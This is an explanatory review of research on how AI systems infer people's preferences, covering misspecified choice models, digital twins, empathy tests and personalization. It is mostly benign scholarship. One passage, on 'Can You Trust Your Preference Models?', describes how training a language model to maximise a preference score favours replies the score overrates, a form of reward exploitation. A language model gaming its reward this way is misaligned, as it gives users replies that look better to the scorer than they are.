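Suppose Omar chooses between tea and coffee ten times and takes tea eight times. The ratio of tea to coffee choices should be exp(β × the difference in value), so a ratio of four to one means that β × the difference is about 1.39. A system that assumes β = 1 estimates that tea is worth 1.39 more to him than coffee, while one that assumes β = 2 estimates 0.69 more. The assumed β changes the estimated strength of his preference, but both systems still infer that he prefers tea.

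In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that this holds generally. Given unlimited observations, a system that uses this rule with the wrong β still ranks all of a person's possible plans correctly. If it only needs to find the best plan, the rule can be wrong in many other ways, as long as the best action is still the one the person takes most often. If a system instead assumes that people always choose the best option, any departure from that assumption can mislead it.

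### Options the person never considered

The formula adds up all the options, so the system also has to know what they were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one with flashy packaging and a plain, cheaper one with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A system that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

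An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this goes wrong. Before the first purchase, the system assigns a 20% probability to the shopper valuing the flashy pack 2 points more than the plain one, and an 80% probability to the reverse. It assumes β = 1.

| Flashy packs bought | Chance the shopper prefers flashy, if the system assumes they saw both | The same chance, if it knows they saw only one |
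|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 65% | 20% |
| 2 | 93% | 20% |
| 3 | 99% | 20% |

A shopper who sees only one pack will buy it even if they would have preferred another, so the purchase is no evidence of which packaging they like. The mistaken system becomes more certain with every visit, and more data of the same kind will never correct it. It would make a similar mistake if the almonds had sold out, the shopper bought peanuts instead, and it inferred that the shopper dislikes almonds.

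Such mistakes are often harmless. Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot how to cross a grid, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points, and gave the robot various wrong lists of the routes those people had considered. For every kind of wrong list, the median loss was zero. The worst results came when the robot's list included the best route, which the person had not considered, and left out other routes that the person had considered. The loss then averaged 2.06 points and reached as high as 24.7. In some of these cases, the person's choice was the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that they wanted the opposite of what they actually wanted.

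Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people have too many options, because this did less damage on average than assuming too few. This is not always safe. In the peanut example, the system's only mistake was to assume one option too many.

### How accurate must the assumed rule be?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct rule for how people choose guarantees nearly correct conclusions about what they want. They proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

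A small error about how people choose can produce a large error about what they want when the choices lie along a continuous range, such as the settings of a heater dial. A user might like a cool room but have an odd fondness for one exact, very warm setting. If the system happens to observe that setting, it will conclude that the user likes warmth. Yet the fondness can cover so little of the dial that the user's overall behaviour is almost exactly what the system assumed. Hong and colleagues proved that, however small the difference between real and assumed behaviour, and whatever the system has observed, there is a possible person about whom its squared error is more than half the largest possible. They consider such people unlikely, because the quirk has to fall on precisely the actions that the system observed.

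The encouraging result rules out such quirks by requiring strong log-concavity, a condition on how behaviour changes as wants change. Roughly, once an option has become less attractive as some want grows, it can't become more attractive again as that want grows further. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla: making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla. If both the real and the assumed behaviour meet the condition, then

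expected squared error about wants ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the average covers the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more clearly to wants. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so any improvement in the assumed rule lowers that limit.

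The guarantee is weaker when c is small. Suppose Omar takes tea half the time, but the assumed rule, applied to his true tastes, predicts 55%. The divergence is 0.005. If both his actual chance of taking tea and the chance the rule predicts would stay between 5% and 95% whatever his tastes, c is 0.0475 and the theorem limits the error to about 0.46. The actual error is 0.2. If the chances could range from 0.1% to 99.9%, the limit would rise to about 3.2, which is too loose to guarantee much. The limit rises because when people nearly always make the same choice, their choices reveal little about how strongly they feel.

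The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid on which going up is the best move when an unknown value is low or high, but not when it is in between. A street with a gym and a cake shop would work the same way. People who are keen on either will walk down it and people who are lukewarm about both will go elsewhere, so someone seen there could be keen on exercise or keen on cake.

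Hong and colleagues then tested how much such errors matter in practice. On three grids, simulated people headed for a goal of unknown value, past traps and a smaller, nearer reward. Some underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, the system had to infer where a player was trying to land. In all these tests, small errors about how people behaved led to small errors about what they wanted.

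They also collected games from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. As the researchers moved the assumed rule from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error about the landing pad shrank, with no sign of a sudden failure. This is encouraging, but the system had to infer only one number in each test, and the researchers had already specified what kind of thing the person wanted.

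### The case that small errors are dangerous

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues measured error as the numerical distance between the real and inferred wants. Doubling every value increases that distance without changing what anyone would choose, while two sets of wants can be numerically close and still rank every plan in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a scale from 0, where two sets of wants rank all plans identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are roughly unrelated.

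Some of the disagreement comes from this choice of measure. Suppose Omar values tea 0.1 more than coffee, but the coffee machine is nearer, so he chooses as if coffee were worth 0.2 more to him than it is. He takes tea 47.5% of the time, but would take it 52.5% of the time if only his tastes mattered. A system that doesn't account for the machine's location will infer that he values coffee 0.1 more than tea. Hong and colleagues would call this an error of 0.2, but on Skalse and Abate's scale it is 1, the largest possible. If an assistant therefore serves him coffee instead of tea, Omar loses 0.1 per cup. Skalse and Abate's proof that no continuous rule of choice is safe from small errors relies on near-ties like this one. Considering only people with strong feelings about the drinks doesn't rule out near-ties, since someone may value tea at 10.1 and coffee at 10.

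On patience, the two analyses differ in more than how they measure error. Reward inference typically assumes a discount rate, which is how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Hong and colleagues showed that, under their conditions, the divergence in behaviour is at most proportional to the error in this rate, so a small enough error about patience produces only a small error about wants. Skalse and Abate proved that without those conditions, however small the error in the rate, the inferred ranking will be at least 0.5 away from the true one for some wants.

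An invented example shows how this can happen. Omar can walk straight home or stop at a café first, and he usually goes straight home. The system assumes that he counts a reward one step later at 0.90 of its value, though he really counts it at 0.89. Two explanations fit his behaviour equally well at the assumed rate:

| | Going home directly | Entering the café | Walking home from the café | Café route at 0.90 | Café route at 0.89 |
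|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest wants | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Extreme wants | 8 | 905 | −1,000 | 5 | 15 |

At 0.90, the café route scores 5 under both explanations, so the system can't tell them apart. At Omar's real rate, the café route is better under the extreme explanation. If the system settles on that explanation and then plans with the correct rate, it will send him to the café.

Nobody would believe that Omar has such extreme wants, and the smaller the error about his patience, the more extreme they must be. If his real rate were 0.899, the later cost would have to exceed 3,000 before the choice reversed. Hong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that only one set of wants fits the behaviour best. Skalse and Abate allow any wants, and they acknowledge that their analysis is a worst-case one, in which a single pair of troublesome wants is enough for a rule to fail. They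 also say that restricting the wants considered might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude what the person really wants.

The two analyses suggest that an assistant's safety depends as much on its assumptions about which wants are plausible as on its theory of how people choose. It also depends on where the assistant applies its conclusions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a correct rule for how people choose is enough to make inferred wants usable in the environment they were inferred from, but doesn't guarantee that they will be a good guide in a different one. An assistant that infers someone's wants from their grocery shopping may therefore misjudge what they want from a holiday.

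### Learning from people's mistakes

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that someone who sometimes chooses imperfectly can be easier to read than someone who always chooses perfectly. If Omar always took the drink he preferred, he would take tea ten times out of ten whether he liked it slightly more or far more than coffee. An observer can tell how strongly he prefers tea only because he sometimes takes coffee instead.

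Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from ideal choice, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and overestimating one's control over events. In small random environments, a system that knew exactly how a person erred could learn more from that person's choices than from an ideal chooser's. This held for every departure except the one based on loss aversion, but only when the departure was at certain strengths and the system had enough observations.

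A driving simulation shows why. Each driver had one of four sets of preferences, and identifying the right set with certainty would yield 1.39 units of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, so watching them yielded only 0.004 units. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them yielded 0.70 units.

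These gains require the system to account for the bias. When it treated biased people's errors as random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Accounting for the right kind of bias, without knowing its strength, was often enough to do better than treating the errors as random, and even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. Nobody has an independent record of what real people want, so Chan and colleagues used simulated people, and these results remain largely untested on real ones.

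Someone's biases are hard to discover from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a system that looks only for the simplest overall explanation can't reliably learn both what a person wants and how they choose from the same observations. The peanut purchase, for example, fits both a shopper who likes flashy packs and one who missed the plain pack.

### What people say as well as what they do

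A language model can also learn from what people tell it, and the shopper could say that they hadn't noticed the other pack. But interpreting speech also requires an assumption about how people decide what to say. A user who tells a travel assistant "whatever's easiest" may have no preference, or may have one and be too polite to mention it. The right interpretation also depends on which requests the user knew they could make, since someone who never asks for an aisle seat may not know that they can.

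*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes an early system that used people's requests for particular flights to infer lasting preferences, such as for an airline or a low price, so that it could choose from other flights later. *Where and What* (2026) also reasons back from what people say to what they want. To make recommendations, it compares how well a user's remarks fit with liking an item and with disliking it. *QuickLAP* (2025), which learns from a user's words and physical corrections together, calls it infeasible to write down a rule for how people produce free-form remarks. Instead, it uses language models to translate a remark such as "slow down near schools" into an estimated change in preferences. Without an explicit rule, however, a wrong assumption is harder to find.

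Language models contain some information about which wants are plausible, which the café example lacked. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), models reliably gave sensible reasons for a choice when asked to explain it. Preference learning guided by such reasons predicted people's choices better than a comparison method that used random features, in experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 people on films. Feedback in people's own words could improve the predictions further, and it consistently made people more likely to endorse the result.

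Inferring preferences from behaviour remains difficult even for capable models. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified about 63% of people's preferences between options and 52% of their preferences about the order of steps from their actions. Walking to a restaurant also reveals less about a person's tastes when the alternative is closed, so a test in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) varied which restaurants were open.

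Even the standard used to judge a model can assume a rule about how people choose. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares language models that recommend flights with an ideal assistant, which updates its beliefs after each choice the user makes. In this task, the user's preferences stay fixed, and the user always chooses the flight they most prefer. A model could match the ideal assistant perfectly and still misread the preferences of a real person who always takes the first flight on the list.

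Developers also use the rule that people pick better options more often when they train language models. People compare pairs of replies, and a preference model learns to score replies so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will pick, just as with tea and coffee. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate the rule's assumptions. For example, people may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. The comparisons also come from many people, so the scores depend partly on whom the developers asked and how they combined the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the scores therefore don't represent a neutral human preference.

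Small errors in such a score can grow once a developer trains a language model to maximise it. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that this training can systematically favour replies that the preference model overrates, so the errors don't average out. Suppose 100 replies are equally good and the preference model misjudges each by about one point, too high as often as too low. Its average error is close to zero, but it will typically overrate its highest-scoring reply by about 2.5 points.

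## How accurately can AI systems model individual people?

Developers can also model a person without a theory of how people choose. They can build a digital twin by giving a language model a large amount of data about one real person to answer questions as that person would, then check how well it predicts the person's answers. Most twins are meant for market research and social science, not for helping the people they imitate, but testing them shows how closely a language model can represent an individual.

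Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published data that many of these tests use. They built and scored their twins like this:

1. A representative sample of 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their background, personality, knowledge, spending and attitudes to risk.
2. The researchers held back each person's answers to 88 of the questions and put the rest into a language model's prompt.
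3. The model answered the 88 questions as that person.
4. About two weeks after the first three rounds of questions, the people answered the 88 questions again, which gave the self-consistency ceiling.

On a yes-or-no question, a twin scores 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. On a numerical scale, its score falls in proportion to its error. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale's range and scores 0.833.

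The twins scored 71.7% on average, which is about 88% of the 81.7% that people scored against their own earlier answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar result. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for two hours, and the transcripts went into the twins' prompts. In early versions of the study, the twins reached 83% to 86% of people's own consistency on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The figure depended on the version and on whether the twins also had survey answers. In February 2026, a start-up based on this work raised $100 million.

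### What the baselines reveal

These percentages still need a baseline, and Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) provided one in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and put the same questions to their digital twins. The table shows the results averaged over 164 outcomes.

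| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could be due to chance. A model with no personal information was only 0.014 less accurate.

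The scores are high because an answer that is close to correct gets most of the credit. If everyone answers 3, 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale, a program that answers 4 for everybody is never off by more than one point, so it scores at least 0.83 without any information about anyone.

The correlation is a better test of whether a twin captures what is particular to a person. For each question, it measures how closely differences between the twins' answers follow differences between the people's answers, so a program that always answers 4 gets no credit. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic data might answer 3 for both, while twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers are off by one point on average, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control.

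Personal data improved the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, which is still low. If a twin's answer is in the upper half of all the twins' answers, the person's own answer is in the upper half of people's answers only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation rose much more on some questions. On one measure of lacking control, full data raised it from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy hardly changed.

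Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across all of one person's answers instead of across people. Some statements get stronger agreement than others from almost everyone, so a twin that only gave the average answer to each question could do well on that measure. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation on the Twin-2K-500 data. The correlations within each person's answers were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would give.

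Peng and colleagues tried several models and prompts. Their main results came from GPT-4.1, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 data did no better overall. The highest correlation from any setup was 0.232. The test was hard because the new studies often had little to do with the information given to the twins. For example, someone's personality scores and financial knowledge may be little help in predicting whether they would share a particular news article. The self-consistency ceiling also makes a correlation of 1 impossible.

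### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins' answers differed from people's:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.
- Stereotyping: the twins relied heavily on demographics. Their answers were closer still to those of twins that had only the 14 demographic facts.
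- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias: the twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more comfortable with hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew too much and reasoned too well. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to get it right whether or not the person had.

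Zhang and Ma's results include extreme cases of hyper-rationality. One of their questions tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's guesses about how many African countries there are. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a story about a risky vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but the refusal rate among twins was between 0.2% and 9.4% for the five models whose figures the study reports. Among newer models, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects that the researchers looked for, while the others reproduced five to seven.

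Twins can also appear more human than they are when tested on famous experiments. People tend to stick with preselected options, and the twins did so strongly in a classic test of this tendency but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic test.

The first three distortions are the most worrying in an assistant, because they mean that its model of a user may mostly describe people like that user. The error will be small for typical users and large for unusual ones.

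### Better results in 2026

The strongest evidence for twins comes from the version of their study that Park and colleagues published in November 2026, which includes the missing baselines. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and people's consistency in their own answers each method closed.

| Method | Accuracy on the General Social Survey | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
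|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model with extra training | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| People two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Personal information clearly matters here. Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, but an interview closed half of the gap, and adding survey answers brought that to two thirds. Interviews and surveys together also roughly halved eight distortions in the overall pattern of answers, such as too little variety and exaggerated political divisions. They improved predictions of personality, but not of what people chose in economic games played for real money, where the twins' choices remained too rational.

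The model's extra training used other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on. An assistant will often lack this advantage, because nobody has collected such answers for most of what users ask.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) also found a large benefit from personal data. The researchers used a German survey that has followed households since 1984 and was never meant for building twins. They gave three freely available models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and tested them on 183 other questions. One of the models scored 65% to 66% with no personal data, 70.6% with demographics, and 76.2% with all the data together. Across the three models, the best score was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590. At that correlation, a twin places someone in the correct half of the population about 70% of the time.

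These twins probably did so much better than those of Peng and colleagues partly because the questions they had seen were more like the questions they had to answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann split a single pool of questions at random, so a twin asked about someone's home would usually have other answers about that home. Park and colleagues' interviews may have overlapped with the survey in a similar way, but Peng and colleagues complained that outsiders couldn't check this because the transcripts weren't public. Such overlap makes a twin look better at understanding people than it is, but it isn't necessarily a flaw in an assistant, since users often return to subjects they have discussed before.

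Other results also suggest that relevance matters more than quantity. When Zhang and Ma's twins predicted answers to a personality questionnaire, the information most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as everything the researchers had. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested predictions of whether 30 people would buy each of 20 products at a given price. A small model that read a person's full survey history was right 57% of the time on one round of answers and 56% on another. When the researchers replaced the history with answers to seven questions about controlling spending and liking unusual brands, plus a rule for when each mattered, the same model was right 62% and 63% of the time. Larger models that read the full history did no better. However, random guessing would be right half the time, and people agreed with their own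 earlier answers 85% of the time, so the improved twins closed only about a third of the gap between chance and people's agreement with themselves.

Reorganising a full history helps less. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) used a model to rewrite the survey answers of 100 people as three-part profiles covering each person's background, how they make decisions and what they value. Predictions based on the profiles were about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the original answers. Most of the gain came from the part about values, and the gain was concentrated in predictions about purchases. Letting the model speculate more freely when writing the profiles made no reliable difference.

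Digital twins work less well when they are built from casual writing. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person (*Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, 2026). For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for scores picked at random from the general population. Gemma, a smaller model, was off by only 0.47 without reading any posts, so GPT-4's advantage over random scores may not have come from the posts.

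GPT-4's accuracy also varied widely between people. Its estimates of openness were off by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most users in the study were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that assumed everyone was open would usually be nearly right, but it would be badly wrong about the least open users, whose personalities were the most important to detect.

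### Can twins replace people's answers?

Companies that sell digital twins hope to survey them in place of real customers. For that purpose, getting the average answer right may be enough. But the twins' average answers in Peng and colleagues' study were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly as accurate as a poll of ten people.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), Wang, Hunt and colleagues asked whether researchers could use digital twins to survey fewer people without losing precision. They reconstructed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data and found that twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differed from the average. Both can be true because randomly reassigning the twins' answers to different people would leave the average unchanged but remove any information about individuals.

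Researchers can correct a constant bias, like Ada's, by comparing the twins' answers with some real ones, but this can't recover differences between people that the twins never captured. Wang and colleagues found that newer models and richer personal data improved the twins' performance in some ways but didn't reliably reduce the number of people a study needed.

Unlike a polling company, an assistant should put accuracy about individuals first, because its user gains nothing from its being right about the average person. It can also ask the user, which the twins in these studies couldn't do. The studies don't test whether a more accurate picture of the user leads to better help.

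### Tests of empathy

Language models look far more impressive at answering questions about feelings than at predicting people's survey answers, which mostly reflect preferences and opinions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies of those tests.

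*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) distinguishes cognitive empathy (understanding what others think and feel) from affective empathy (sharing their feelings). On a test of what emotion someone would feel in a described situation, GPT-4o scored 80%, psychology students 71%, and two other leading models of the time 71% and 73%. Three models got perfect marks for explaining misunderstandings, bluffs and white lies in short stories, but the human scores used for comparison came from children aged 12 or younger.

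The same models scored 12 to 14 points on affective empathy, far below the average of about 44 for psychology students. That test is a questionnaire in which people describe their own emotional reactions. A model's answers may reflect how its developers trained it to describe itself, so they are weak evidence about how it treats a user.

High scores on tests of cognitive empathy are evidence of knowledge about emotions, but they don't show that a model can tell what a particular person feels. The test designers decide the correct answers in advance, based on theory, expert opinion or what most people say. Suppose an item describes Lena, who just learned she didn't get a job in another city. The correct answer is "disappointed", and a model trained on thousands of similar stories will choose it. But a real Lena might be relieved, because she had applied only to please her father. "Relieved"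 would be wrong on the test but right in Ickes's procedure, which compares guesses with what the person reports having felt.

The fictional Lena has only the feelings that the test item implies, and the item includes all the facts needed to infer them. Real people leave facts out, so the models' 81% can't be compared with the much lower scores people get in Ickes's procedure. A test with an answer key mainly measures knowledge of how people usually feel. That knowledge is useful, and it is the kind digital twins are strongest in.

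### Form and function

Recognising an emotion is only part of responding to it. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters judged replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. They gave replies from three language models higher average empathy ratings (4.14 to 4.20) than replies from people with a background in psychology (3.71). The models' replies also tended to follow a template.

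*HEART* (2026) compared people and models on longer conversations. Twelve people and 16 models wrote the next reply in 300 unfinished conversations between someone seeking support and someone offering it, with three of the people answering each conversation. Raters who didn't know who had written the replies then compared them in pairs. When one reply came from a model and the other from a person, raters preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties.

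The models kept returning to reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while the human supporters used a wider range of approaches, including offering new ways of looking at the problem and encouraging people to rely on their own strengths. In the 20 conversations where the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or unwilling to accept help, the best models no longer did better than the average human supporter, only as well. The human supporters more often pointed out the tension or set a boundary, but the models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked in other conversations.

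The researchers conclude that language models reproduce the form of empathic behaviour more faithfully than its function. A reply such as "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard" has the form, but it would suit almost anyone in distress. To serve the function, a reply has to fit the person's situation and help them with it, which depends much more on an accurate picture of them. Therapy researchers make a similar distinction between feeling understood and being understood accurately.

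*HEART* provides better evidence about form than about function. Its raters were onlookers judging single replies, and the study didn't measure whether a reply made anyone feel or cope better. The claim that people serve the function better rests mainly on their more varied approaches and on 20 difficult conversations. Only 12 people wrote the human replies, which may not represent what a close friend or an experienced counsellor would have written. The team also included researchers from Hippocratic AI, whose own model came second in the ranking.

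## Does knowing more about the user produce better answers?

Language models usually give better answers when they know more about the user, but most of the benefit comes from the first few relevant facts. Some of that benefit would remain even if the facts came from someone else with similar interests. The studies of digital twins measured how well models predict people. Other experiments changed what a model knew about a user and measured whether its help improved.

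### Requests that rest on a mistake

Knowing what a user believes is especially useful when the belief is wrong. Suppose someone runs a Python program and gets a ModuleNotFoundError, which means that Python can't find a package the program needs. The package is installed, but in a different Python environment (a separate setup with its own packages) from the one running the program. The user assumes the package is missing and asks an assistant to reinstall it, but reinstalling it where it already is won't fix the error. An assistant that works out why the user is asking can check which environment is active and switch to the right one.

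This example comes from *BASIS*, in which Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 390 cases where a request rests on a mistaken belief. They also examined 100 real sessions between programmers and coding assistants, and found that 47 began with an incomplete or incorrect instruction. The assistant noticed and addressed the problem in only nine of these. It followed the instruction in 22, and in the other 16 it asked a question but didn't address the user's mistake. All 100 sessions had more than eight turns, and long sessions may go wrong more often than short ones.

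Language models wrote the 390 cases, each with up to ten earlier turns in which a simulated user tries things and sees what happens. The model being tested must identify the user's belief, describe the relevant parts of their profile (such as expertise and preferences), and propose a solution. A second model marks each answer against a checklist, and the score is the percentage of items the answer covers. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's scores on the 120 cases about preferences.

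| | Asked only to help, no earlier turns | Told to consider the user, no earlier turns | The same, five turns | The same, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 38.6 | 42.1 | 63.5 | 67.3 |
| Profile | 20.7 | 21.8 | 36.2 | 44.4 |
| Solution | 19.4 | 29.4 | 71.0 | 78.4 |

Telling GPT-5.6-Sol to work out the user's belief and profile before answering raised its solution scores by 13 points on average across the four kinds of case. Telling it to reason step by step, without mentioning the user, raised them by less than two points. However, every case in the test contains a mistaken belief, so the test always rewards looking for one and doesn't measure the harm of doubting a user who is right. In the coding sessions, 53 of the 100 opening requests were complete and correct.

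Ruan and colleagues then gave models the user's true belief, true profile or both directly, and solutions generally improved. When they instead gave the models a belief and profile from a randomly chosen other case, every model's average score fell. This is good evidence that the models use information about the user and that the information has to be correct. It is weaker evidence of how much the information helps, because a false account of the user can also mislead a model about the problem.

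GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions scored 78 after ten turns, although its description of the user scored only 44. One reason is that a good solution rarely requires a full picture of the person. To fix the Python error, the assistant needs to know that the user overlooked the environment, but not whether they are a student or an engineer. The earlier turns also contain information about the problem itself. In another case, a cook tries to make soup stock by dissolving sesame paste in a pot of boiling water, then whisks a little of it in a bowl and gets a creamy sauce. The assistant can learn from this that the cook thinks the paste works like a stock cube, and also that the paste is good for making sauce. Some of the improvement over ten turns therefore comes from knowing more about the task.

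### The first few facts help most

GPT-5.6-Sol gained 42 points from the first five turns of the preference cases and seven from the next five. Ruan and colleagues tested another model, MiniMax-M2.1, after every turn. Its solution score on the preference cases rose from 34.6 with no earlier turns to 51.1 after one, 60.1 after two, 70.2 after five and 74.3 after ten. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from the first two turns. On the software cases, the first two turns brought only a third of the gain and the score was still rising at the end, perhaps because a software fault takes longer to narrow down than a preference.

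Past a certain point, extra information about the user can make answers worse. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model different numbers of a real person's past records, most relevant first, and compared its output with what that person had chosen or written. The six tasks included predicting how many stars someone gave a product from their review and writing a headline in that person's style. The study's quality index combines all six tasks.

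| Past records | Quality index | Cases made worse than with no records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | |
| 1 | 97.56 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 31.7% |

Average answer quality peaked when the model had five records about the user, and a single record produced more than half of that gain. Quality fell at ten records, while the share of answers made worse rose throughout. Even with five records, nearly a quarter of answers were worse than if the model had known nothing about the user. The average still improved because the other answers gained more than these lost.

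The best number of records varies by request, so Liu and colleagues trained a small program to add records one at a time and stop when another was unlikely to be worth including. It could also use none. Compared with always supplying five records, the program used a little over half as much text and made 15.0% of cases worse instead of 23.2%. When the researchers forced it to add three more records after it would have stopped, the additions helped in 9.9% of cases and did harm in 35.9%. Deciding whether to add a record is like deciding whether to ask a question, except that the main drawback of a record is that it may distract the model.

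*Less is More* (2026) tested recommendations for 50 users and found that four older models did no better with 50 items from a user's history than with five.

### How much of the gain is personal?

A user's history can improve an answer without revealing anything particular to that user. If someone is rating a kettle, their old four-star review of a toaster shows the model how they use the star scale, but it also shows what four-star reviews look like in general. Somebody else's four-star toaster review would show what such reviews look like nearly as well.

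Researchers can separate the two by replacing the user's records with another person's. When Liu and colleagues swapped in a different user's whole profile, answer quality fell by two points on an index where the user's own profile scored 100. It fell by only 0.9 points when they replaced individual records with other people's records on similar subjects. They also measured the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual answer. Compared with having no records, the user's own records raised this probability by 0.041, other people's records on similar subjects by 0.024, and the swapped profile by 0.005. Relevant records from other people therefore provided about three fifths of the gain, and the rest came from the records being the user's own.

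That estimate depends on how good the matches are, and swapping in a random person's history exaggerates the personal part. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) showed why in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using a model that assigns news articles to one of 15 categories. They gave the model either six earlier articles from the user's history or one of several substitutes.

| History the model saw | Accuracy |
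|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and similar in text | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None | 74.5% |
| None, with a model trained to work without history | 77.1% |

Replacing the user's history with a random person's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but most of that drop came from the harm done by irrelevant articles. A model trained to work without any history was only 2.3 points less accurate than one with the right history. The same problem affects the comparisons with shuffled beliefs and profiles in *BASIS*. Against the carefully matched articles, the user's own history was better by only 0.9 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero with three training runs.

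The model's training data also included most of these users. When Romanova and colleagues trained it on half of the users and tested it on the rest, giving it a new user's own history instead of a similar user's raised the score by 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. For users in the training data, the gain was 3.2 points. The model may have learned to recognise particular histories and reproduce what those people usually wrote about, which would not help an assistant meeting someone for the first time.

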